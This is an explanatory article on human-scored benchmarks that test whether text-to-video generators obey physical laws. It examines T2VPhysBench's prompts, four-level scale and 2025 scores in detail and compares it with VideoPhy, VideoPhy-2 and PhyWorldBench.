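# Human-scored benchmarks of physical law in text-to-video models, and what limits their scale

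## What it means for a generated video to obey a physical law

A text-to-video model turns a written description, the prompt, into a video clip, commonly five to ten seconds long. Clips from recent models can pass for real footage at a glance, but objects in them often slide through each other, vanish, or speed up with nothing pushing them. Since about 2024, researchers have built benchmarks to measure how often this happens. Each has a fixed set of prompts and a procedure for scoring the clips that different models make from them. Many benchmarks use human scorers because automated scores have often matched human judgement poorly. Researchers call the model under test the generator.

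"Physics" means several things in this work, and a clip can be right in one sense and wrong in another, partly because of how a generator makes it.

### From noise to a clip

Most current generators combine two networks. The tokenizer compresses a video into an array of numbers called a latent and expands latents back into frames. The denoiser, a much larger network, works only on latents. In the models that *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) studies, the tokenizer encodes the opening frame alone, packs each later group of four frames into one time step, and shrinks height and width by a factor of eight each.

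To make a new clip, the program fills a latent with random noise and changes it in small steps. At each step the denoiser takes the current latent and the prompt and returns a direction of change. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, write the step as

Z(next) = Z + Δt · v(Z, t),

where Z is the latent, t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a clean clip), and v is the denoiser's output. The field calls v a velocity, which is confusing here: it describes how an array of numbers moves from noise towards a picture, and has nothing to do with the speed of a ball in the scene. In most generators all the frames sharpen together, so no part of the program works out where the ball is now and then where it must be next.

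In training, developers mix noise into the latents of real clips and adjust the denoiser so that its output matches the direction that leads back to the real clip. The usual error is the squared difference between the two directions, which has no term for mass, momentum or gravity. *Physics-Grounded Fluid Video Generation with a Simulation Dataset and Dual-Stream Optical-Flow Supervision* (2026) points out that, for fluids, training a model only to reconstruct pictures does not directly reward correct momentum.

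The incentive is weak because a wrong speed can change very few pixels. In *The Latent Clock*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran simulated videos of a colliding ball through eight tokenizers, which compressed and expanded them without generating anything new. The output matched the original pixels more closely than it does when the same tokenizers process ordinary footage. Even so, one tokenizer spoiled 58.3% of the collisions, and in six of the eight, most of the failures came from a wrong rebound speed.

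*Phantom* (2026) adds a physical term to the training error and raises its weight gradually from zero, though such a penalty discourages violations without preventing them. Ordinary training also teaches a generator more about motion than one might guess from its objective. Esmati and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of one generator, and these told possible from impossible videos with about 81% accuracy. Classifiers trained on the compressed latents alone did no better than chance. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the result as statistical regularities that correlate with physical behaviour without acting as hard constraints.

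The regularities a model learns help it less on scenes that are unlike its training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained generators from scratch on simulated moving balls. For uniform motion, a large model's velocity error was 0.012 within the range of speeds and sizes it had trained on, against a measurement floor of 0.010. Outside that range the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor a larger network reliably lowered it. These were small models trained on flat, cartoon-like scenes, so the results are weak evidence about commercial systems. They are still a reason to distrust a generator's success on common scenes as evidence about unusual ones.

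### One collision and four different scores

Kang and colleagues also give a strict definition. A video obeys a law if there is a series of physical states (positions, velocities and so on) in which the law's equation gives each state from the one before, and drawing each state produces the matching frame. A rater sees only the frames and must infer the states from them.

A white pool ball moving at speed v hits a resting red ball of the same size and mass head-on. Momentum conservation requires that the balls' velocities along that line just after contact add up to v. Pool balls lose little energy when they collide, so the white ball should nearly stop and the red ball should leave at almost v. A score for a clip of this shot may reflect any of four things.

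| What the score reflects | What a rater checks in the pool clip | A clip with this fault alone |
|---|---|---|
| Picture quality | The image is sharp and steady | The collision is right, but the cloth shimmers and the balls blur |
| Semantic adherence | A white ball strikes a resting ball, as the prompt asked | The white ball rolls past and misses |
| Physical plausibility | Everything visible could happen under real physics | The red ball sets off just before the white ball touches it |
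| Agreement with a named law | The speeds after contact add up to the speed before | The white ball stops dead and the red ball leaves at 60% of v |

The clip in the last row is the hard one to judge. Most viewers would probably accept it, and reasonably, since the balls could move this way if the red one were two-thirds heavier than the white one. The motion is wrong only because the two pool balls have equal mass. To notice the error, a rater has to estimate the balls' speeds with momentum in mind. If the balls miss each other, the clip offers no evidence for or against conservation of momentum, and a scoring sheet should have a way to record that.

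These scores can differ widely in practice. In *PhysicsLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) had people rate 439 generated robot clips, with separate scales for plausibility and for completing the task. For some prompts, raters also judged whether the clip showed a property stated in the text, such as a liquid's thickness. On those prompts, the generator MAGI had the highest mean plausibility, 3.10 out of 4, but completed only 6.7% of its tasks. Its robot often barely moved, which left little motion that could violate a physical law.

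In *PVBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar split using mostly automated scores. Seedance 2.5, the strongest text-to-video model they tested, scored 92.2 out of 100 for following the prompt and 30.0 for mechanics and conservation laws.

A benchmark can name a physical law on its scoring sheet without testing it. *WorldModelBench* (2025) awards a point for each of five laws, but its items are in effect a careful check of plausibility. It words Newton's first law as objects not moving without external forces. The actual law concerns changes of motion, so a ball already rolling on a frictionless table needs no force to keep going. The other four items cover deformation, liquids, solid objects passing through each other, and floating. The 60% clip would earn all five points, because no item concerns how fast the balls separate.

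### What a viewer can see of a law

Physical laws relate quantities such as mass, force and energy, while a video shows shapes that change position. A quantity is observable if a viewer can see it or work it out from what is visible. Observability varies a good deal, even within the pool shot.

A viewer cannot observe force directly in a video. In the simulations of Fu and colleagues, a contact lasts about 4 milliseconds, while one frame at 24 frames per second lasts about 42, so the collision falls between two frames. The viewer sees only the resulting change in speed.

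Viewers can infer an object's mass from a video only by assuming something about it. Kang and colleagues gave all their simulated balls the same density, so a ball's size indicated its mass. Viewers can also compare the masses of pool balls because they know the balls have the same mass, but they can't do this for two unfamiliar boxes.

Energy conservation is harder still to judge from video. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the speed squared, and a collision turns some of it into heat and sound that no camera records. A loss of kinetic energy is therefore not enough to show a violation, but a gain with no source clearly is. In the 60% clip, taking the masses as equal, kinetic energy falls to 36% of its starting value, which is consistent with energy conservation because the rest could have become heat. The clip still violates conservation of momentum, because the collision can't turn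 momentum into heat or sound.

Even a careful rater may mark down a correct clip if they expect the white ball to stop dead when it hits the red one. A white ball that was rolling without sliding keeps its spin through the collision. Friction with the cloth then drives it forward again, and it settles at about two-sevenths of its original speed. The rater can't see the spin because the ball is plain white.

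A generated clip also lacks a reliable length scale or frame rate, so no one can say whether a ball moves at one metre per second or two. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing two objects in the same scene. Two blocks of different mass that slide down identical ramps should arrive together, whatever the units. The paper shows a generated clip of one sliding block that looks fine, and another in which two blocks arrive at different times. The pool shot can also be checked without real units. The sum must hold even if the speeds before and after are in pixels per frame, provided that the camera stays still and the balls move across the picture, not towards the lens.

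The prompt can change what is testable. Suppose it says that the red ball weighs twice as much as the white one. If the collision loses no energy, the white ball should bounce back at a third of its original speed while the red ball moves off at two-thirds. Viewers still can't see the mass, but they can check for a definite outcome. Milkey and colleagues wrote 30 prompts of this kind, each giving an ordinary-looking object a property its appearance does not suggest. One describes the tea in a teapot as thick like molasses. In Wan 2.2's clip, the tea poured like water, and the clip received the top plausibility rating. Of the 47 clips that raters found plausible on such prompts, 34 did not show the stated property, which a rater could not have noticed without reading the prompt.

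### Prompts that start from a law

The prompt determines how much of this a benchmark can test. An everyday-scene prompt like "friends play pool in a crowded bar" resembles what users type and will reveal many faults, such as melting hands or balls that merge. But the video may never show a clean collision, and if the motion looks odd, it is hard to tell which law the video broke. The writer of a first-principles prompt starts with a law and describes a scene that tests it, such as "a white pool ball rolls straight into a resting red ball of equal mass, seen from above by a fixed camera".

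*T2VPhysBench* (2025), a human-scored benchmark of twelve laws, takes the law-first approach. Its scenes for linear momentum include carts that collide elastically and a person on a skateboard who throws a heavy object and recoils. These scenes are fairly ordinary, so the approach differs mainly in that the designers knew which law each clip would test before anyone generated it.

A drawback of law-first prompts is that they call for scenes, such as overhead views of isolated collisions, that are presumably rarer in training footage than bar scenes. If generators rely on similar training examples, as the models of Kang and colleagues did, a low score will partly reflect an unfamiliar scene. A benchmark of such prompts shows more clearly whether a model obeys a particular law, but it is a worse estimate of how often an ordinary user will see something wrong.

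### General quality suites, and the use of generators as simulators

People who want a single score for a video generator usually use a general benchmark suite, and VBench is the best known. Its extended version, *VBench++* (2024), divides video quality into 16 dimensions, including motion smoothness, flicker and the spatial relations between objects. In the pool example, these dimensions cover picture quality and much of semantic adherence, but a red ball that moves away smoothly at the wrong speed loses no points.

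Thozhiyoor and colleagues found that six recent generators all scored around 0.8 on VBench, but none scored above 0.42 on the team's own tests of physical relations. The two scales differ, so these scores cannot be compared directly. The low scores on the physical tests are more telling, because the team had already discarded clips without basic, qualitatively correct motion.

*VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the team behind VBench, accepts the criticism, describing what the original suite measures as "superficial faithfulness" and reporting that many of its scores are nearing their ceiling. The new suite adds physics, mostly by putting yes-or-no questions about a clip to another AI model. OpenAI's Sora scored 62% on its mechanics questions, while human raters gave a Sora model 0.15 out of 1 on the conservation laws of *T2VPhysBench*. The two benchmarks use different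 prompts, judges and scoring rules, and *VBench-2.0* also excludes clips whose opening does not match the prompt. Both results can be sound, but neither is an overall measure of how well Sora obeys physical laws.

For an advertisement or a film, picture quality and rough plausibility may be all that matters. Engineers need more physical accuracy when they want to use a generator as a simulator, in which a robot can practise or test a plan without touching real objects. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) announced a model for robotic manipulation built on its video generator. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) promoted Sora 2 as more physically accurate than earlier systems and described world simulation as a goal, although OpenAI closed the Sora product in April 2026. A robot that learned to push from clips like the 60% one would learn the wrong relation between a push and its result, even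 though the footage looks normal. Chen and colleagues add that manipulation needs real dimensions and exact object positions, which a viewer's overall impression does not provide.

### Ways of scoring, and how to compare them

Human raters watch a clip and score it on a fixed scale. A vision-language model (VLM) judge takes frames from the clip and a question, and returns a verdict. A measurement-based evaluator tracks objects from frame to frame and tests their motion against an equation. An automated score that replaces human labels is a proxy, so its users need to know how closely it matches the raters' scores.

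Suppose that raters mark five pool clips from 1 to 5, and a proxy scores the same clips from 0 to 1.

| Clip | Raters | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.9 |
| B | 4 | 0.7 |
| C | 3 | 0.4 |
| D | 2 | 0.6 |
| E | 1 | 0.2 |

AUC is the chance that the proxy ranks a randomly chosen good clip above a randomly chosen bad one. A clip counts as good if the raters gave it 3 or more. Three clips are good and two are bad, which makes six good-bad pairs. The proxy orders five of them correctly and reverses C and D, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

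Correlation uses the whole range of scores, with no cutoff between good and bad. It runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). Pearson correlation measures how nearly the two columns fall on a straight line, and here it is 0.88. Spearman correlation compares only the rank orders, and here it is 0.90 because the proxy swaps one neighbouring pair.

Milkey and colleagues asked ten vision-language models directly whether clips were physically plausible and got a mean AUC of 0.53, barely better than chance. Chen and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.77 between their automated physics scores and the average scores of ten raters.

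Both statistics measure how well the proxy orders the clips and ignore the overall level of its scores. Adding 0.1 to every proxy score in the table raises the proxy's average for the generator by 0.1 but leaves the AUC and both correlations unchanged. A proxy can therefore rank clips well and still misestimate how often a generator obeys the law.

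## T2VPhysBench, a human-scored benchmark from laws to scores

Researchers judge a proxy by how well it matches human scores, so they first need sound human scores. *T2VPhysBench*, released in May 2025, is a good case to follow from the choice of laws to the final table. Its design is simple, and the paper reports enough numbers for readers to check some of the arithmetic.

### Twelve laws and 84 prompts

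T2VPhysBench covers twelve laws in three groups of four. The Newton group has the three laws of motion and universal gravitation. The conservation group has energy, mass, linear momentum and angular momentum (the momentum of spinning objects). The third group, called phenomenon principles, has Hooke's law (a spring's change in length is proportional to the force on it), Snell's law (how light bends as it passes from one material into another), the law of reflection, and Bernoulli's principle (in a steady flow, pressure falls where the fluid speeds up).

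T2VPhysBench has seven prompts for each law, 84 in all. The paper prints fewer than twenty of them, not counting variants for two side experiments. Here is one for each law, with the longer ones shortened.

| Law | Sample prompt | Does the prompt give the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's first law | "A person quickly pull out the paper pressed under the water bottle" | No |
| Newton's second law | "A ball rolls by, a person kicks it" | No |
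| Newton's third law | "A man in a boat, paddling hard backward with an oar" | No |
| Universal gravitation | "A man throws a ball upward" | No |
| Energy | "Two balls collide, one stops, the other moves" | Yes |
| Mass | Water goes from one cup to another, "the total amount remains the same" | Yes |
| Linear momentum | A white pool ball hits a resting ball, then stops "and the stationary ball flies out" | Yes |
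| Angular momentum | A spinning skater pulls in her arms "to spin faster" | Yes |
| Hooke's law | "Pressing a spring hard, the spring shortens a lot" | Yes |
| Snell's law | "A pencil in the water looks bent" | Yes |
| Reflection | "Throw a ball diagonally at a wall and it will bounce off diagonally" | Yes |
| Bernoulli's principle | "A spinning ball bends in flight" | Yes |

In this sample, the generator has to predict what happens next for the Newton prompts, while the other eight prompts include the outcome. This makes the groups hard to compare. When the prompt says that one ball stops and the other moves, a generator can succeed by illustrating the sentence, and a rater who checks the clip against the sentence is mostly scoring semantic adherence.

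There is a case for stating the expected outcome in the prompt. Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) deliberately did so for every prompt in *PhyGround*, a later human-scored benchmark. "A ball rolls across a table" has several legitimate endings, and in many of them the ball never reaches the edge, so they extended the prompt to make the ball fall off. The generator then has to attempt the event, and raters know what to look for.

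This works well for events that might otherwise not happen, but it doesn't help with the part of the law that the prompt leaves out. In the 60% clip, the white ball stops and the other ball moves off, as the momentum prompt specifies. Only a rater who compares the speeds before and after contact will notice the violation, and T2VPhysBench describes no step for measuring them.

The energy prompt describes nearly the same collision. The 60% clip doesn't violate energy conservation, so two raters could watch the same footage and correctly score it differently, depending on which law they had been told to check.

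Other prompts can't test the equation they represent. The designers say their second-law scenes apply a known force and check that the acceleration matches the prediction, but "a person kicks it" gives neither a force nor a mass, so a rater can check only that the ball changes course in roughly the direction of the kick. Hooke's law is about proportion, so testing it takes at least two presses of different strength, and the sample prompt has only one.

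T2VPhysBench also lists the spinning-ball prompt under the wrong law, Bernoulli's principle. A spinning ball curves because its surface drags air around with it, which deflects the air to one side and pushes the ball to the other (the Magnus effect). Bernoulli's equation ignores friction in the air, and without friction the spin would not affect the air at all. The Bernoulli prompt in which a hairdryer holds up a ping-pong ball has a milder version of this problem, since drag from the rising air provides most of the upward force. Raters can still score both scenes sensibly, but the scores are poor evidence about Bernoulli's principle. The spinning-ball prompt also doesn't specify the direction of spin, so a ball that curves the wrong way for its spin will probably pass.

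### Ten generators, three raters and four levels

The ten generators came out between 2023 and 2025. Five were closed commercial systems: Kling, Sora, Pika 2.2, Dreamina and Hailuo. The paper lists the other five as open: Wan 2.1, Mochi-1, LTX Video, Qingying and Stable Video Diffusion (SD Video). The designers asked for short widescreen clips, usually about four seconds long at 720p, but the available settings varied by product. Hailuo's clips lasted six seconds, for example, and LTX Video's had a lower resolution.

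Some products also changed the prompt before generating anything. ByteDance's Dreamina, for example, used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to expand it. A score for such a product reflects both the rewriting and the generator, which may not have received the prompt as the benchmark's designers wrote it.

Three undergraduate or graduate students scored every clip independently, a manual procedure that the designers took from the earlier benchmark VideoPhy. Each rater chose one of four levels:

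- Level 1, worth 0: the clip fails to show the intended physical behaviour.
- Level 2, worth 0.25: the clip clearly violates the law.
- Level 3, worth 0.5: the clip is largely correct, with minor inaccuracies.
- Level 4, worth 1: the clip follows the law fully.

The final score is the average over prompts and raters. Taken at face value, the design produces 840 clips and 2,520 labels.

The bottom two levels are in an odd order. If the prompt asks for the pool shot and the white ball rolls past the other ball, the clip gets 0 because it doesn't show the intended behaviour, even though nothing in it is physically wrong. A clip in which the balls meet and the resting one shoots off at twice the speed of the white one clearly violates the law, but it gets 0.25. The scale therefore combines semantic adherence with physics, and a generator loses more for ignoring the prompt than for breaking the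 law.

An average of these scores is hard to interpret because 0 means "no evidence" and 0.25 means "bad evidence", although a builder could argue that a clip without the event provides no evidence and so deserves no credit. The wording of Level 1 is also loose enough that a rater might use it for a very bad violation. A separate question about whether the event happened would have cleared this up with little extra work.

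T2VPhysBench makes the step from Level 3 to Level 4 worth twice as much as either of the other steps, to reward fully correct clips. A generator whose clips all reach Level 3 averages 0.5, the same as one whose clips are fully correct half the time and show nothing relevant the other half. If the levels were evenly spaced, the first generator would average 0.67 and the second would still average 0.5.

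### The 2025 scores

| Generator | Newton | Conservation | Phenomena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Qingying | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Kling | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Mochi-1 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Pika 2.2 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| LTX Video | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Sora | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Dreamina | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
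| Hailuo | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| SD Video | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Alibaba's Wan 2.1 scored highest, at 0.42, and SD Video scored lowest, at 0.19. T2VPhysBench claims in its abstract and introduction that every model scores below 0.60 in every category, but Qingying scores 0.63 on phenomena. The results section correctly limits the claim to Newtonian and conservation laws.

Conservation was the weakest group for every generator except SD Video, where it tied with phenomena. The average scores across the ten generators were 0.36 for Newton, 0.19 for conservation and 0.38 for phenomena. The team concludes that conservation laws are substantially harder for these models.

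Some of the weakness on conservation may instead come from clips that failed to show the intended behaviour, which the scale scores as zero. This is a different fault from showing the behaviour and getting the physics wrong. The lowest score above zero is 0.25, so an average below 0.25 must include some zeros, and nine of the ten conservation scores are below 0.25. LTX Video and Dreamina both average 0.13, so at most about half of their labels can be above zero (0.13 / 0.25 = 0.52) and at least about half must be zeros. The published averages don't show how much each fault contributes.

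These scores are now out of date. Lin and colleagues had people rate eight newer generators on a scale from 1 to 5, and the two best, Google's Veo 3.1 and Alibaba's Wan 2.2, both averaged 3.28. We can't use the two sets of scores to measure how much the field has improved, because the newer study used different prompts and a different scale from T2VPhysBench in 2025, and also gave each generator a first frame. The newer scores do suggest that people still found many faults in 2026.

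### Telling the generator which law to follow

A user might hope to fix bad physics by asking for good physics, and the team tested this in a side experiment. They took a plain prompt, such as one about a compressed spring that springs open. For the first hint they added a sentence that names the law ("Please follow the Conservation of Energy"). For the second they also explained how the law applies to the scene. *T2VPhysBench* gives these scores:

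| Law | Plain prompt | Law named | Law explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's first law | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Newton's second law | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Newton's third law | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Universal gravitation | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Energy | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Mass | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Linear momentum | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Angular momentum | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Hooke's law | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
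| Snell's law | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Reflection | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bernoulli's principle | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

With the full explanation, five laws score higher than with the plain prompt, four score lower and three are unchanged. The mean over all twelve laws is 0.30 with the plain prompt, 0.30 with the law named and 0.35 with the law explained. The rise comes entirely from Newton's third law, without which the three means are 0.31, 0.28 and 0.31.

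The third law may have done so well because its explanation describes what the viewer should see. In the plain prompt, a man in a swimming pool paddles backward with his arms. The explained version adds that he should move forward as the water pushes back on him, which a generator can draw without modeling reaction forces. The gravitation explanation also describes visible motion, with the ball slowing as it rises and then falling back, and that score doubled. The explanation for energy is about stored energy turning into kinetic energy, and the one for Snell's law is about light rays changing direction. Neither describes a motion that a generator could copy. The energy score rose by 0.06, and the Snell's law score did not rise. This is a guess from a handful of cases, since the paper prints only five of the twelve explanations.

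A larger experiment in *PhyWorldBench* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) supports it. Each scene had one prompt that gave only the event and another that added its physical consequences without citing any law. All seven open generators followed the physics more often with the second prompt. The gains were small, the largest being from 0.123 to 0.177 for CogVideoX-1.5 and the smallest from 0.062 to 0.067 for Open-Sora-Plan, and no generator scored above about 0.20. *PhyWorldBench* left closed generators out of this experiment because outsiders cannot check whether the product has rewritten the prompt. The illustrations of the *T2VPhysBench* hint study include clips from two closed generators, Dreamina and Pika 2.2.

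T2VPhysBench correctly reports that better prompts did not fix these generators' failures, but the claim that hints don't help is too broad. Naming a law seems to help little, while describing the visible result helps somewhat. Part of that improvement is semantic adherence, because the generator is following a fuller description.

### Asking for the impossible

In a second side experiment, the team replaced the ordinary prompts with what it calls counterfactual prompts, which describe impossible events. In one, an apple falls from a tree, stops in mid-air and floats back up to the branches. In another, a bomb at rest explodes into two fragments that fly off in the same direction.

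The averages run from 0.17 for Kling to 0.48 for Pika 2.2. The mean over the ten generators is 0.34, a little above the 0.31 for ordinary prompts. These scores are hard to interpret because the paper is unclear about what a high score means. The team states that the scores keep their earlier meaning, but on an impossible prompt, full marks could go to a clip where the apple floats up, as the prompt asked, or to one where it falls to the ground, as the law requires.

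T2VPhysBench draws conflicting conclusions about generators that are told to violate physical laws. The abstract says they often do so, which requires low scores to mean that they followed the prompt and broke the law. The results section reports that they score poorly even with these prompts and takes this as an inability to understand impossible physics, which requires low scores to mean that they failed to show the impossible event.

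Kling scored exactly 0.00 on the phenomenon prompts, so every label was a zero. This supports the results section's account. If raters had been rewarding obedience to real physics, they would have given a clip that broke the law on request 0.25, the score for a clear violation. Zeros throughout make more sense if the "intended behaviour" was the impossible event and Kling didn't show it.

That would match what Gu and colleagues saw in a similar test, where a request for a glass of wine with reversed gravity produced a still image of an ordinary glass. Failures often came from generators turning the request into something more reasonable. None of the twelve generators they tested fully succeeded on more than 4.2% of such prompts.

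A deeper problem with the experiment is that no result could have counted in a generator's favour. The team treats compliance with a request for impossible physics as a sign that generators match surface patterns, and failure to comply as a sign that they don't understand impossible physics. But a generator that supplies a floating apple when a filmmaker asks for one has followed instructions. The ordinary prompts better test whether it has also learned that apples fall.

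The team also points out that the rankings changed. Wan 2.1 fell from first place to joint sixth, and Kling from third to last. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of averages is about −0.17, so a generator's rank in one set barely predicted its rank in the other. The team takes this as evidence of memorised patterns, but it could equally come from measuring a different skill, or from what appear, judging by the numbers, to be very few scores per generator.

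### How many scores are behind each number

Each cell in the main results table averages 84 labels, from four laws, seven prompts per law and three raters. Every label is a multiple of 0.25, so the average must be a multiple of 1/(4 × 84) = 1/336, or about 0.003. These steps are small enough that a score rounded to two decimals could take any value.

Instead, all thirty printed category scores are multiples of 1/48 (about 0.021), allowing for rounding. The table has 0.13, 0.15, 0.17, 0.19 and 0.21 but no 0.14, 0.16, 0.18 or 0.20. Twelve labels would give steps of 1/48, and no smaller number of labels fits all thirty scores.

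Multiples of 1/48 are also multiples of 1/336, so the stated design can produce these scores, but it is unlikely to do so by chance. Between the table's lowest score, 0.13, and its highest, 0.63, only 25 of the 51 two-decimal values are rounded multiples of 1/48. All thirty scores are among those 25, which is roughly as likely by chance as thirty heads in a row.

The averages column supports the same conclusion. SD Video's three printed scores, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.19, have a mean of 0.197, which rounds to 0.20, but the table gives 0.19. If the exact scores are 10/48, 9/48 and 9/48, the mean is 0.194, which rounds to the printed 0.19. The same is true of Kling, and the other eight averages are also consistent with scores out of 48.

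The counterfactual scores are even coarser. All thirty are multiples of 1/16, as four labels per cell would give. The paper prints one impossible scene per law. If the team used no others, each group has four scenes and each clip has one score instead of three. The 36 scores in the hint study are also multiples of 1/16. Each covers a single law, so they would fit one score for each of four generators. The example clips printed for that study do come from four generators: Qingying, Dreamina, Pika 2.2 and Wan 2.1.

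These are inferences from rounded numbers, and there are innocent explanations. The three students may have discussed each clip and agreed on one score, as many annotation teams do. The main table would then rest on three prompts per law (4 × 3 = 12 scores per cell). The other four of the seven prompts could belong to the side experiments: a plain prompt, its two hinted versions, and one impossible scene. That would account for all seven, but it doesn't fit the description of averaging over all prompts and annotators. The team could settle this by publishing the individual labels.

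The small number of scores limits how far anyone should trust the ranking. Each generator's average rests on 36 scores, twelve per cell, and Wan 2.1 leads Qingying by a total of 0.75 points across all of them. Moving a single clip from "minor inaccuracies" to fully correct adds 0.5. In the hint study, a change of 0.06 would be one clip moving by one small step, so most of the changes in that table could be chance. The large rise on Newton's third law is harder to attribute to chance, even with four clips.

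Scores agreed on by the raters would also hide how often they had disagreed. The team reports no measure of inter-rater agreement, and with three student raters, one lenient or strict rater can shift every average. Lin and colleagues make the same criticism of small rater pools in general.

### The limit the team names

The team acknowledges in an appendix that manual scoring limits how far the benchmark can grow and how quickly anyone can rerun it. Under the stated design, adding an eleventh generator would require 84 new clips and 252 new labels. Adding a thirteenth law would require 70 clips and 210 labels for the existing ten generators, not counting hint or counterfactual tests. Companies replace their generators often, and scoring new versions of all ten would take another 2,520 labels. The team writes that growing the benchmark will take either substantial annotation effort or "the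 development of reliable automated proxies".

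## Choosing the laws and writing prompts that make them visible

T2VPhysBench gives each of its twelve laws seven prompts, and several of those prompts can't show whether a generator obeys the law. More raters would not help, because the clips lack the evidence. A benchmark builder can avoid much of this problem before generating any video, by choosing which laws to cover, how many prompts to write for each, and how much detail to specify. The builder also has to decide whether to supply a first frame and whether to ask for impossible events.

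### Starting from materials, actions or physics topics

*VideoPhy* (Bansal, Lin and colleagues, 2025) groups its prompts by the kinds of material that interact. GPT-4, a language model, wrote candidate captions, and the team discarded any that were unclear, too intricate or in the wrong group. That left 688 prompts: 289 in which solids interact with solids, 291 in which solids interact with fluids, and 108 in which fluids mix. The prompts are short, such as "Bottle topples off the table" and "Ink spreading in still water".

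VideoPhy prompts don't name physical laws. Raters decide whether each clip matches its caption and whether it fits the physics they know from daily life. CogVideoX-5B, the best of twelve generators, passed both tests for 39.6% of prompts, and no other generator reached 20%. Generators did especially badly on prompts with two solids, such as a hammer hitting a nail. These results show which kinds of prompts generators fail on, but not which law they broke, since a bad hammer clip might show a bending hammer or a nail that sinks before anything touches it.

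In *VideoPhy-2*, Bansal, Peng and colleagues (2025) started from actions instead. They took more than 600 from existing collections of real video, and two groups of students independently removed those with little motion, such as typing. After removing duplicates, they had 197 actions: 143 sports and other physical activities, and 54 things people do to objects. Google's Gemini model wrote 20 prompts for each, 3,940 in all. The team told Gemini to describe visible contact between objects, leave out feelings and smells, and include several events. For example, they preferred a prompt in which an archer draws the string, releases the arrow and hits the bullseye to one in which the archer only releases the arrow.

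VideoPhy-2 argues against tying each prompt to one law. A prompt about a stone placed on the surface of a pool is meant to test buoyancy, but if the generator drops the stone from a height, the clip mostly tests gravity. The rules are therefore chosen after the clip is generated. Gemini describes the clip, then derives three physical rules from that description. Bansal and colleagues' ICLR 2026 slides list two for a tennis clip: the ball moves in an arc, and it changes position after being hit. Raters mark each rule as followed, violated or impossible to determine.

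The objection is sound for any clip that departs from its prompt, but the remedy means that two generators given the same prompt are no longer tested on the same thing. If one shows the stone already lying on the bottom, its rules will concern a stone at rest, which is easy to get right. A benchmark builder who wants to compare generators on one law can instead keep the law fixed and record such clips as untested.

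Raters found violations of about 40% of the VideoPhy-2 rules on conservation of mass or momentum, and of under 20% of those on reflection or buoyancy. Bansal and colleagues use the momentum label loosely, however. They apply it to a Sora clip in which a frisbee rises before the hand touches it, a fault any viewer can see without comparing speeds. The 60% pool clip would satisfy both tennis rules if someone rewrote them for pool balls.

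Gu and colleagues organised *PhyWorldBench* more like a physics syllabus. Its 1,050 prompts span ten categories, with five topics per category, seven scenes per topic and three wordings per scene. Six categories cover fundamentals such as motion, energy and light, three cover combinations such as human movement, and the last, Anti-Physics, covers impossible events. For each scene, annotators listed in advance the objects that must appear, the event that must happen and the physical consequences that should be visible. A clip passes on physics only if it shows every consequence.

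Pika 2.0 did best, with 26.2% of its clips passing on both prompt and physics, and LTX-Video did worst, with 6.2%. These averages depend heavily on which topics are tested. Pika scored 51.9% on object motion, 22.8% on interactions such as collisions and friction, and 2.0% on scale and proportion, where an object's size should affect how it behaves.

The number of generators differs between versions of the paper. The abstract that Gu and colleagues published in the ICLR 2026 proceedings gives ten, five open and five proprietary. The longer preprint evaluates twelve, seven open and five proprietary, which agrees with its total of 12,600 clips (12 × 1,050). However, its abstract still describes the twelve as five open and five proprietary, and the caption above its twelve-row results table still gives ten. The results quoted here are for twelve generators.

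| Benchmark | Starting point | Prompts | Best generator | Clips that pass on prompt and physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPhy | Materials | 688 | CogVideoX-5B | 39.6% |
| VideoPhy-2 (2025 preprint) | Actions | 3,940 | Wan2.1-14B | 32.6% |
| PhyWorldBench | Physics topics | 1,050 | Pika 2.0 | 26.2% |

These percentages depend on the prompts and scoring rules as well as the generators. CogVideoX-5B had the highest score on VideoPhy, 39.6%, but scored 25.0% on VideoPhy-2, where the prompts describe more events and raters use a five-point scale.

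### The joint score and the hard subset of VideoPhy-2

The VideoPhy-2 ranking uses 590 of the 3,940 prompts, three per action, and most generators made one clip for each. Sora made only 60 because the team had to produce them by hand. Raters score every clip from 1 to 5 for semantic adherence and, without seeing the prompt, for "physical commonsense", roughly physical plausibility. The team averages three raters' scores on each measure, rounds to a whole number, and passes the clip only if both results are at least 4. A clip averaging 3.67 and 4.33 therefore passes, but one averaging 5 for adherence and 3.33 for physics fails because 3.33 rounds down to 3. The joint score is the share of clips that pass.

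A physics score alone rewards clips in which nothing happens. As Bansal and colleagues point out, if physics is scored only on clips that follow their prompts, a generator that followed one prompt in a thousand, and got the physics right that once, would score 100%. A joint score, which counts the clips that both follow their prompts and are physically plausible, avoids both problems. It doesn't show why a clip failed, so a benchmark should also report the two scores separately.

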